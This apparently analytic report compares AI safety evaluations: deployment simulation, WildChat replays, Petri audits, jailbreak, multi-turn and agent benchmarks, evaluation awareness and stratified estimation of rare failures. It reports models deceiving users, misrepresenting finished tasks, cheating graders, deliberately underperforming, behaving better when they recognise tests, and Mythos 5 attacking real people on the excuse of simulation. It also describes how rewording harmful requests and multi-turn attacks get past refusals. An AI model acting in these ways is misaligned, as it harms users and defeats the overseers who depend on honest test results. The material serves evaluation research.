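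Clinicians who reviewed answers to difficult conversations saw a smaller improvement, though they compared the October model with the older GPT-4o. They found 52% fewer undesired answers about self-harm, 42% fewer about emotional reliance and 39% fewer about psychosis and similar conditions. Self-harm therefore showed the largest gain in the clinicians' review but the smallest in the automated tests. The use of a different model for comparison may explain this, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

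The measured size of an improvement in factual accuracy can depend heavily on the test. On prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI found that GPT-5 Thinking made 65% fewer false claims than its predecessor, o3. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions of which both models answered about 55% correctly, GPT-5 Thinking's error rate was 13% lower (40% against 46%). On three tests that ask for long answers about people, places and concepts, it made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. A reader who had seen only the SimpleQA results would have expected a minor improvement. Web access probably explains part of the difference, since the models could browse when answering the ChatGPT prompts but not on SimpleQA.

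### Two conflicts in 2026

Challenging Prompts and deployment simulation identified different problems with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. On the hard prompts, OpenAI found a decline in only one area, gore, where the share of safe answers fell from 80.0% for GPT-5.5 to 70.8%. The simulation showed no significant change in gore but forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, where the two models' hard-prompt scores were almost identical (94.4% and 94.8%).

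OpenAI's August update did worse than the model it replaced on a hard safety test, but not in experiments with real users. *GPT-5.6* (2026) compares the update, a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, with the model it was replacing in ChatGPT, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. In one test, another model plays a difficult user over a long conversation. The share of unsafe replies about self-harm rose from 3.3% with the old model to 9.9% with the new one, a change OpenAI calls statistically significant. But in experiments with real users, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

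The test may have found a weakness that appears only when someone pushes the model for many turns, which few users do. The two models scored almost the same (93.7% and 93.4%) on the fixed self-harm prompts in Challenging Prompts, which fits this explanation. The experiments may also have missed a real increase. If the old model failed as rarely as GPT-5.4 did, at 3.7 per 100,000, a tripling would mean about 4 failures in 100,000 responses from the old model and 11 in 100,000 from the new one. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 6% of the time.

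## Do different safety tests rank models alike?

Researchers outside the AI companies can't check a safety ranking against production traffic, so they usually compare it with another test. If two tests with very different prompts put models in the same order, both may be measuring something real, or they may share a flaw. OpenAI has compared production traffic with one public substitute, the WildChat conversations.

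### Replaying public conversations

Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 random WildChat conversations through o3 and four newer OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. This is deployment simulation with public conversations instead of private ones. For each of 18 kinds of misbehaviour, they ranked the five models once by its rate on WildChat and once by its rate in production. Spearman's rho between the two rankings averaged 0.57, which is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00002). The average for Challenging Prompts in the last section was 0.35, but that covered four models and only disallowed content.

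A rho of 0.57 still means that many pairs of models are ranked in the wrong order. Williams and colleagues report that WildChat replays put two GPT-5-series models in the right order 63.9% of the time, which equals a Kendall's tau of 0.28. Guessing would give 50%. A rho of 0.57 among five models would normally mean at least 70% of pairs are in the right order. One possible reason for the difference is that Sheahan and Carroll included o3, an older model that may be easier to tell apart from the rest.

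Many of these failures would also occur only a few times in 100,000 replies, so two models with similar failure rates will often swap ranks by chance.

The rates predicted from WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those predicted from replays of recent production traffic. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on the WildChat conversations at about the rate seen in production, although users wrote them more than a year before the model existed.

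The forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agentic work, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished tasks. The average error there was about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few enormous misses probably inflate that average, which can't reflect a typical forecast because 95% of all forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. WildChat contains very little agentic work, which would explain the weaker forecasts.

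Outsiders also can't usually read a model's raw chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the chain of thought from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty got about three times worse. This makes sense, since concealed uncertainty depends on what the model was thinking.

### Petri and a near-perfect match

Public conversations also allow comparisons between developers. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four laboratories answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, then used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They gave it no list of rules because developers disagree about what a model should refuse. They could compare the resulting ranking for 11 of the models with scores from Petri, an automated testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025.

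Petri uses one language model, the auditor, to test another. The auditor receives a short description of a scenario and plays it out over many turns, acting as the user and making up the results of any tool calls. The scenario might give the tested model access to private information or put its professional duties in conflict with its ethics. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for faults such as deceiving the user or helping with a harmful request.

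Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a version of Petri with 181 scenarios. Anthropic ran each scenario with two auditors and had three judges score every transcript, which gave 1,086 sets of scores per model. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores mean little because they depend on the largely arbitrary number of scenarios that could bring out each fault. It has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

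The WildChat and Petri rankings agreed closely, with a rho of 0.973 (worked through in the first section) and 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order. This is surprising, since WildChat consists of brief, everyday chats from 2023 and 2024 and Petri of invented high-stakes situations. But the agreement doesn't show that either ranking matches production, and nobody has production rates from all four laboratories to check.

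Judges with similar opinions may also have influenced the results of these tests. OpenAI models judged all of the WildChat replies, and one of the three judges in Anthropic's January results was GPT-5.1. Sheahan and Carroll repeated their ranking with o3, another OpenAI model, as the judge, and only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. This suggests that the ranking depends little on which OpenAI model is the judge, but it doesn't show whether a judge from another company would agree.

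### Why the two rankings might agree

Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations and don't choose between them. Models may have a broad tendency to behave safely in both easy and hard settings, in which case ordinary chats would be a simple way to predict how they behave in dangerous situations. Or Petri's average may depend largely on common, fairly minor faults, such as making things up, hiding uncertainty or complying too readily. Then both tests would mostly measure everyday quality, and their agreement would be poor evidence about the high-stakes failures that Petri was built to find.

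Comparing the WildChat ranking with each of Petri's separate scores would help to decide whether there is a broad tendency. If there is, the rankings should match for helping with a terrorist plot as well as for small exaggerations. Anthropic's results give some reason to doubt this, because different models did best and worst on different scores. GPT models were the least likely to take drastic action that nobody had asked for, while Grok 4 stood out for misleading users about what it had done.

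A third explanation is that the 11 models differ so much that almost any test would rank them correctly. The Petri scores come from Leike's January 2026 post *Alignment is not solved*, which describes rapid improvement during 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, behaved much better than the two Claude models from May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, behaved better still. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved. Two tests that both favoured newer models would rank the models similarly even if the tests had nothing else in common.

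Release date alone is unlikely to explain a match this close. If the two rankings were related only through release date, their correlation would be roughly the product of their separate correlations with date, so each of those would have to be almost 0.99. Petri doesn't rank models so strictly by date. Gemini 3 Pro came out in the same month as Opus 4.5 but ranked below it, and only GPT-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 at the top.

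The tests also agree on most pairs of models released close together. Listed by release date, the 11 models form ten pairs of consecutive releases. The tests disagree on only two pairs of models in total, so they agree on at least eight of these ten, where guessing would average five. They also agree on most pairs with similar scores. A rho of 0.973 with two reversed pairs means that one model moved past two others, so nine of the ten pairs of neighbours on Petri's list are in the same order on WildChat.

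The wide spread is therefore only part of the explanation. One remaining weakness is that Sheahan and Carroll had to infer the names of some models on Leike's chart from their release dates.

### Single messages and longer attacks

Other pairs of safety tests agree far less. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models with 2,006 single harmful prompts each. They also ran an average of about 470 attacks per model in longer conversations, where the attacker could respond to a refusal and try again.

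The table shows the eight models whose two failure rates differed by more than 15 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest single-turn rate. Ranks among these nine are in brackets, where 1 is the safest.

| Model | Successful single-turn attacks | Successful multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% (1) | 11.2% (2) |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% (2) | 24.7% (4) |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% (3) | 23.5% (3) |
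| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% (4) | 73.4% (8) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% (5) | 43.5% (7) |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% (6) | 7.9% (1) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% (7) | 88.3% (9) |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% (8) | 28.9% (5) |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% (9) | 30.9% (6) |

Rho for these nine models is 0.40, which understates how well the tests agree because the models in the table were chosen for their large gaps. Adding the other four Claude models, which all had single-turn rates below 3.7%, raises rho to between 0.5 and 0.63, depending on their exact order.

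Most of the disagreement comes from Amazon's three Nova models. Rho for the other six models is 0.89. A third of the single prompts worked on Nova 2 Lite, but multi-turn attacks worked on it less often than on any of the other 14 models. There is no obvious reason for a model to resist persistent attackers better than one-off requests, so the two sets may well differ in more than length. They may ask for different things, and Conley and Chang selected prompts partly because they had worked before.

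The multi-turn rates are also less precise than the number of attacks suggests. There were only about 97 conversations per model, with nearly five attacks in each, and attacks in the same conversation are likely to succeed or fail together. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are effectively tied. Gemini 3 Pro's rise from 18% to 73% is far too large to be chance, though, and a buyer who had seen only the single-turn results would have badly underestimated its weakness. (Cisco sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in results like these.)

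Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*. They compared five models on five standard safety benchmarks, then on 100 harmful requests combined with 30 known jailbreaks. GPT-5.2 came first on both. Grok 4.1 Fast came last on the standard benchmarks, with 66.6% safe answers, but second on the jailbreak test, with 46.4%. Rho between the two rankings is 0.3, or 0.8 without Grok. Ma and colleagues describe Grok as last or near-last on every measure, which its second place on the jailbreak test contradicts.

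Grok's ranking may depend on whether reasoning is switched on. In Cisco's tests, it resisted multi-turn attacks better than Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning on, matching the order in Ma and colleagues' jailbreak results, but worse with reasoning off.

Ma and colleagues used an open Qwen model to discard easy questions from three of the five standard benchmarks in that study, including BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. Qwen3-VL, a relative of that model, then scored 45% on BBQ, the lowest of the five. This could reflect the bias against the selecting model that Phang and colleagues described. Without BBQ, Qwen3-VL would average 89.0% and rank second instead of fourth.

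### Overtly suspicious wording

Many safety tests contain requests whose wording makes the harm obvious, for example by naming a crime and mentioning a wish not to be caught. To study how much this wording matters, Golchin and Wetter (2026), of the data company Labelbox, took three widely used test sets and removed the overtly suspicious language while keeping the harmful aim. In *Intent Laundering*, they report results for ten models on both versions. The last column gives the rank correlation between the models' rankings on the two versions, calculated from the published rates.

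| Test set | Average rate of harmful answers, original wording | Average rate, reworded | Rho between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.9% | 87.5% | 0.20 |
| HarmBench | 10.6% | 79.1% | −0.11 |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5% | 88.1% | 0.42 |

The models that looked safest on the original requests were sometimes the worst on reworded ones. On HarmBench, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave a harmful answer to only one of the 200 original requests, fewer than any other model. On the reworded requests, they had the two highest failure rates, 89% and 83%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rose from sixth place to a tie for first, although it still failed 70.5% of the time.

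Some of these changes in ranking are noise. On the original AdvBench requests, eight of the ten models failed nine times or fewer, so a couple of answers could change their order. Golchin and Wetter also found so many near-duplicates among the set's 520 requests that they kept only 207. But GPT-4o's change is too large to be due to chance.

In their original wording, AdvBench and HarmBench rank the ten models almost identically, with a rho of 0.97, which is as close as the match between WildChat and Petri. They agree so closely because both use blunt wording, and a model trained to notice that wording does well on both. When the same requests are reworded, both rankings change substantially and the correlation between them drops to 0.50, mostly because of GPT-4o.

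Golchin and Wetter conclude that such tests fail to represent real attackers, who rarely state their intentions so plainly. That is plausible for determined criminals, but the study has no data on real attackers, and many ordinary users are blunt. A test with obvious wording may be a reasonable guide to how a model treats an angry or careless user. GPT-5.1 reworded the requests and also judged the answers, so the exact failure rates depend on what it classified as the same harm.

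### Narrow tests and broad averages

The clearest disagreements are between safety tests for agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared how four benchmarks rank 12 models. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether it obeys instructions planted in what it reads, and ODCV-Bench measures whether it misbehaves to achieve a result. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

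Kendall's W, a measure of overall agreement, was 0.10 for the four benchmarks. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four random rankings. A value of 0.10 corresponds to an average rho of −0.2 between pairs of benchmarks, so the four agreed slightly less than random rankings would on average.

Small comparisons can also create false patterns. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) first tested seven models in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. Models that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly at recognising harmless behaviour in records of other agents' work (rho = −0.64), which suggested a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven from the same 18 would show a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

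Tests of similar behaviour agreed better. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test, which both measure willingness to help with harm, though the range of uncertainty is wide (0.17 to 0.97).

But when Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, benchmarks that claimed to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. This is strong evidence because the models ranged from very small ones to some of the largest open ones, and benchmarks should agree more easily when models differ that much. In some cases, benchmarks with a similar format agreed better than benchmarks with the same subject.

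These weak correlations are compatible with the near-perfect match between WildChat and Petri, because averages agree better than their parts. Suppose that narrow safety tests correlate with one another at 0.2. The correlation between the average of k such tests and the average of k others is then

0.2k / (1 + 0.2(k − 1)).

The correlation between two averages would be 0.83 with 20 tests in each, and 0.96 with 100. But the average of 100 tests would correlate at only 0.44 with any one further test. An overall safety ranking could therefore be almost perfectly repeatable and still poorly predict how models rank on a particular danger.

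Petri averages over 181 scenarios, and 10,000 WildChat prompts cover many situations. The formula shows only how such a match could arise, because it assumes that both averages draw on the same mix of behaviours, which is doubtful here. Still, a rho of 0.973 doesn't require a strong common tendency behind every kind of safe behaviour. A company worried about one risk, such as an agent obeying instructions hidden in a web page, should look at a test of that risk.

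### Do safety scores mostly measure capability?

A safety test may also rank models by how capable they are. *Safetywashing*, an influential paper from 2024, argued that this was common. As Conley and Chang summarise it, scores for truthfulness, human preference and resistance to fixed attacks correlated strongly with general ability and training compute. Scores for bias, calibration and resistance to adaptive attacks correlated much less with either. Developers could therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety.

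When a safety test's scores correlate with capability, they add little to what a capability benchmark already shows. The test can still be sound, because a model that knows more will probably say fewer false things, which benefits its users.

The bias benchmark BBQ, for example, may measure something other than bias. Desai and colleagues found that its accuracy score ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. They add that it is often the only bias benchmark that developers report for new commercial models.

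The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, in which a model reads 571 records of agents' actions and labels each as safe or unsafe. The benchmark's main score, F1, correlated strongly with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge (rho = 0.76). The share of safe records that a model labeled correctly barely correlated with MMLU (rho = 0.16).

F1 has another flaw as a basis for ranking. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. If a fraction p of the records are unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time gets

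F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

Labeling every record "unsafe" gives an F1 score of 0.69, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. That beats five of the 21 models tested, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

More capable models also do worse on some safety tests. In fictional scenarios that gave a model a reason to blackmail someone or leak information, Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge were less likely to behave well (rho = −0.44). Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against its smaller versions, Mini and Nano. The 2024 warning therefore applies only to particular tests and scoring rules.

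The WildChat ranking may partly reflect how capable the models are. The judge could flag any fault, and Sheahan and Carroll list hallucination and poor instruction-following among the ordinary failures that may also drive Petri's average. Newer models make fewer such mistakes partly because they are more capable.

### Models in the middle

Tests disagree most about models that are neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under many combinations of benchmark and scoring method. The standard deviation of a model's rank was below 0.8 places for the six most stable models and between 1.3 and 2.6 places for seven models in the middle and lower part of the table. The rank of one of those seven, a model adapted for finance, varied across nine places.

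Even changing the judge's instructions can reorder similar models. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) judged the same set of answers from six models with 12 different prompts. Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings averaged 0.89, so about 94% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. The safest and least safe models kept their places, and nearly all the reversals were among the other four. Those four include GPT and Claude Sonnet models, close alternatives that a buyer is likely to compare.

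## Does recognising a test change the ranking?

Many hard safety prompts describe situations that a model would rarely meet in ordinary use, and a capable model may notice this. If it then behaves better than it would with a real user, its score will overstate how safe it is. If some models do this more than others, the ranking may be wrong too.

### Three measures of evaluation awareness

Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 produced all the transcripts, and separate copies of GPT-5.2 checked them.

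For the first measure, a copy of the model that had taken no part in the conversation read the whole transcript and judged whether it came from real traffic or a test. For the second, a monitor searched the model's chain of thought for explicit statements that its alignment was being tested, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. For the third, a monitor looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or supervise the model's work.

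Metagaming is a broader idea than recognising a test, as OpenAI explains in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). A model that follows an instruction only because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, whether or not it believes it is being tested.

Four of the six conventional tests measure capability. The other two are groups of alignment tests, which cover scheming, where a model secretly works against what people want from it, and reward hacking, where it cheats to get a good score.

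| Source of transcripts | Identified as a test | States that it is in an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |
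| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions from OpenAI's own work) | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |

The checker recognised nearly every test, mostly from obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests largely involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. A model that behaved better whenever a conversation looked like a test would therefore also behave better in about one in 19 real conversations.

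The scheming results differed widely between the 15 tests, and one test, Sabotage safety eval, supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts. GPT-5.2 stated that it was in an alignment test in 43.7% of that test's transcripts, but never did so in eight of the other 14 tests. The 62% average for reasoning about oversight comes mostly from Sabotage safety eval, where the rate was 96.5%, compared with 5.3% for the median scheming test.

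Williams and colleagues did not include Challenging Prompts in this comparison, so the figures near 100% may not apply to them. Challenging Prompts come from real conversations, like the simulated traffic, and should lack the most obvious cues that they are tests. But the simulated traffic was a random sample, whereas a conversation in which someone keeps pressing for abusive material may look more like a safety tester at work. The rate for Challenging Prompts is probably above 5% and well below 99%.

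By the same reasoning, models are probably less likely to recognise a benchmark as a test if its prompts come from user logs than if they are invented scenarios. Arena-Hard-Auto may be an exception, since its prompts come from Chatbot Arena, which many people visit to try out models.

### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

A model may be able to recognise a test without mentioning it, and may mention one without changing its behaviour. The first of the three measures covers only the ability to recognise a test. The checker was told to look for a test and could read the whole transcript, while the model that wrote the answers had neither advantage. On a scheming test called Literature QA, the checker identified 99.7% of the transcripts as tests, but the monitors found no mention of a test or reasoning about oversight in any of them.

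In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs that six open models recognise tests without saying so. They compared each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then used the average difference in activity to tell WildChat conversations from prompts in MASK, a test of honesty.

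At each model's best layer, the signal would correctly order a pair of prompts, one of each kind, more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet a grader found any sign of awareness in only 0.17% to 6.10% of the models' outputs. Across prompts, the correlation between the internal signal and what the models wrote was never stronger than 0.19. A count of explicit mentions could therefore miss a lot of recognition. But the signal may partly reflect topic and style, which also differ between WildChat conversations and MASK prompts.

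Heidari and colleagues then artificially strengthened the signal in four of the models during text generation. Scores for test awareness in the outputs rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The signal can therefore affect what models write about being tested, but the researchers scored only those remarks and did not measure whether the answers became more honest.

Similarly, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model does not always put into words.

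Test awareness matters for a benchmark if it changes how models behave. The best evidence that it does comes from experiments that alter the awareness but not the task. Researchers can insert a remark such as "this looks like a test" into a model's chain of thought, or delete one, and let the model continue. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which such edits changed how often models, including OpenAI's o3, took covert actions. The paper also says that models often behave more safely when they mention a test, and that knowledge about tests picked up in training may make them behave more safely even when they don't mention one.

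Williams and colleagues also had monitors rate how strongly metagaming influenced GPT-5.2's decisions, from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 on scheming tests, 72.7 on reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in production. These ratings are weaker evidence, because a model's reasoning can't show what the model would have done without metagaming.

But awareness doesn't always make a model safer. The share of alignment-test samples in which o3 mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of training that aimed only to make it more capable. OpenAI found that o3 also reasoned more about oversight, but in many of the tests it misbehaved as often as before or more often. This may be because a model can recognise a test but misjudge what the test rewards. For example, it may conclude that it should follow every instruction, when the right response is to refuse a dangerous one.

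A model may also behave worse because it believes its situation is simulated. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing Claude Mythos 5's cybersecurity skills when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation in simulations and found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

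It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so the supposed simulation may have been more of an excuse than a cause. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other developers' models. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning.

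### When awareness reorders models

Suppose that a model fails on a fraction r of prompts when it doesn't recognise a test. If it recognises the test on a fraction a of prompts, and recognition prevents a fraction s of its failures there, then

failure rate in the test = r × (1 − a × s).

This assumes the model is as likely to recognise the prompts it would fail as the ones it would pass. If recognition makes behaviour worse, s is negative.

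When a × s is the same for every model, all the failure rates fall by the same proportion and the ranking doesn't change. For example, model A might fail 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test, and model B 8%. If each recognises half the prompts and recognition prevents half the failures, their measured failure rates are 7.5% and 6%, and B is still ahead. But if A recognises 96% of the prompts and B only 20%, and recognition still prevents half the failures, the rates are 5.2% and 7.2%. A now looks safer, although B would fail less often with users who don't seem to be testing it.

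The ranking can also change when models recognise the test equally well but respond to it differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured this for two Claude models in an environment that tempts agents to cheat. One version of the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line | Share of cheating prevented |
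|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | 79% |

Fable 5.2 cheats less often in both versions, so the order of these two models doesn't change, but the line doubles the gap between them, from 23 to 46 percentage points. A third model that cheated 20% of the time in both versions would rank ahead of Fable 5.2 without the line and behind it with the line.

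In a wider set of environments of this kind, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model, about 30%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a coding task that had exploitable flaws but was not built as a trap. The researcher's impression is that the two models lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about equally often. If that is right, a ranking based on traps gives Fable 5.2 a large lead that would mostly disappear on other tasks.

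The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line may also act as a reminder to behave well, so some of the drop may have little to do with recognising a test. Still, the two models responded so differently that it would be unwise to assume awareness affects every model equally.

Models also seem to differ in how often they recognise a test. On the same prompts in the study of six open models, Olmo3-32B showed some sign of awareness in 6.10% of its outputs and Nemotron3-49B in 0.17%. Anthropic uses tools that read its own models' internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares how often the tools detected this in Anthropic's automated audits: 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32%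 for Opus 5.

These differences are fairly small, but the figures don't show how much they affect a ranking. As cheema points out, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. The audits give a rough estimate of *a* in the formula but little information about *s*.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports an even higher figure for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may not have believed this each time, and the figure doesn't show how it would have behaved if it hadn't considered the possibility. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, also mentions that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, but doesn't say how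 often. The 96% figure is a reason to distrust Mythos 5.2's absolute scores on such tests, but it can't show which models Mythos 5.2 should rank above or below.

Test recognition may especially distort comparisons between successive versions of a model. If each version recognises tests more often than the last, and recognition usually improves behaviour, the newer model will look safer even if nothing else has changed. UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. But they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). An improvement from training should carry over to ordinary use, but one from test recognition may not.

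Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside organisation declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

The close match between the WildChat and Petri rankings is some evidence that recognising a test doesn't change the ranking much. Petri's invented scenarios should be much easier to recognise as tests than everyday chats, so if awareness had improved some models' Petri scores far more than others', the two rankings should have differed more. But the 11 models compared date from January 2026 or earlier, and Fable 5.2's strong response to a single line suggests the result may not hold for newer models.

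It would be difficult to correct a ranking by measuring each model's awareness of being tested once and adjusting its scores. OpenAI ran two versions of a question-and-answer test in which it told a model that it was in an evaluation. In one version a high score would block the model's release, and in the other a low score would. The model reasoned about the evaluation more as training went on, but only in the first version. An adjustment based on one test could therefore be wrong for another, even for the same model.

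Capability rankings are less vulnerable to test recognition, because recognising a mathematics exam doesn't help a model much with solving the problems. A model could still deliberately underperform. The released version of o3 did so in 10.8% of samples when warned that a high score would have unwelcome consequences for it, but ordinary capability benchmarks contain no such warning. A more likely problem is that a model writes code to pass the hidden tests it predicts instead of doing what the user needs. GPT-5.2 reasoned about grading or oversight in 29% of its SWE-Bench transcripts, and the monitor rated the average influence of this reasoning on its decisions at 9.5 out of 100, compared with 0.25 on AIME.

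## What can hard prompts reveal that ordinary traffic cannot?

A hard prompt can expose a failure that a developer would need tens of millions of ordinary conversations to see. If p is the share of responses that fail, the chance that n random responses contain at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula used earlier for repeated attacks. This chance reaches 95% when n is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. A sample of one million responses will probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million, and a developer would need about 30 million responses to be 95% sure of catching it.

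A new problem may go unnoticed if it appears only once. In their audit of GPT-5.4's traffic, Williams and colleagues assumed that a problem must appear ten times to be noticed, so the audit could reliably detect only problems that occur in at least about 3 of every 100,000 responses.

People query language models billions of times a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026). At one billion queries a day, a failure that occurs once in ten million would happen about 100 times a day. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes such a failure. A model trained to search for bad behaviour wrote a message posing as an anxious, depressed user, and Qwen, an open Chinese model, advised the user to cut their own skin. The speaker calls this behaviour rare, but a developer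 would surely want to know about it before release.

Past traffic is an even weaker guide to deliberate attacks. An attacker who finds a prompt that works can repeat it or post it online, so a failure that occurred once in ten million messages last month could occur thousands of times this month. Old conversations also contain few requests that only a stronger model could carry out. Williams and colleagues warn that even a sample skewed towards risky conversations could miss failures that come with a new ability, if nothing in the old traffic triggers them. A tester can write prompts for such situations before any user encounters them.

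Searching for failures has weaknesses too. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a tester who optimises prompts may find failures too rare to happen in practice, or miss real ones by searching among the wrong kinds of prompt. A successful attack proves that a model can fail, but estimating how often takes more information.

### Turning hard prompts into a failure rate

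The missing information is how the tester chose the prompts. In stratified sampling, a developer divides traffic into groups, tests a random sample from each, and weights the results by each group's share of traffic:

estimated failure rate = W₁ × k₁/n₁ + W₂ × k₂/n₂ + …

Here W₁ is the first group's share of traffic, n₁ is the number of its prompts tested, and k₁ is the number that fail. The formula is the weighted sum used earlier to explain how rankings change, with measured failure rates in place of the true ones. The developer can test far more risky prompts than a random sample would contain, because the weights correct for the oversampling.

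Suppose that a filter flags 1% of traffic as risky, and the developer tests 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged prompts:

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 1% | 99% |
| Prompts tested | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Failures | 50 | 0 |
| Failure rate within the group | 1% | 0% |
| Contribution to failures per 100,000 prompts in use | 10 | 0 |

The estimate is 10 failures per 100,000. Without the weights, 50 failures in 10,000 prompts would give an estimate of 500 per 100,000, which is 50 times too high.

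The flagged part of the estimate is fairly precise, with a margin of error of about 2.8 per 100,000, but the unflagged part is less certain. A group with no failures in 5,000 prompts could still have a failure rate as high as 0.06%, by the rule of three. Since unflagged prompts make up 99% of traffic, they could account for up to about 59 failures per 100,000. A single failure among the unflagged prompts tested would have tripled the estimate, to about 30. To bring the upper limit on unflagged failures below 10 per 100,000, the developer would have to test about 30,000 unflagged prompts and find no failures.

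The filter is good at finding risky prompts, since flagged prompts lead to failures at least 17 times as often as unflagged ones. But it might catch anywhere from one in seven of the failures to all of them, because the unflagged group is so large that it could contain most of the failures even if its failure rate is very low.

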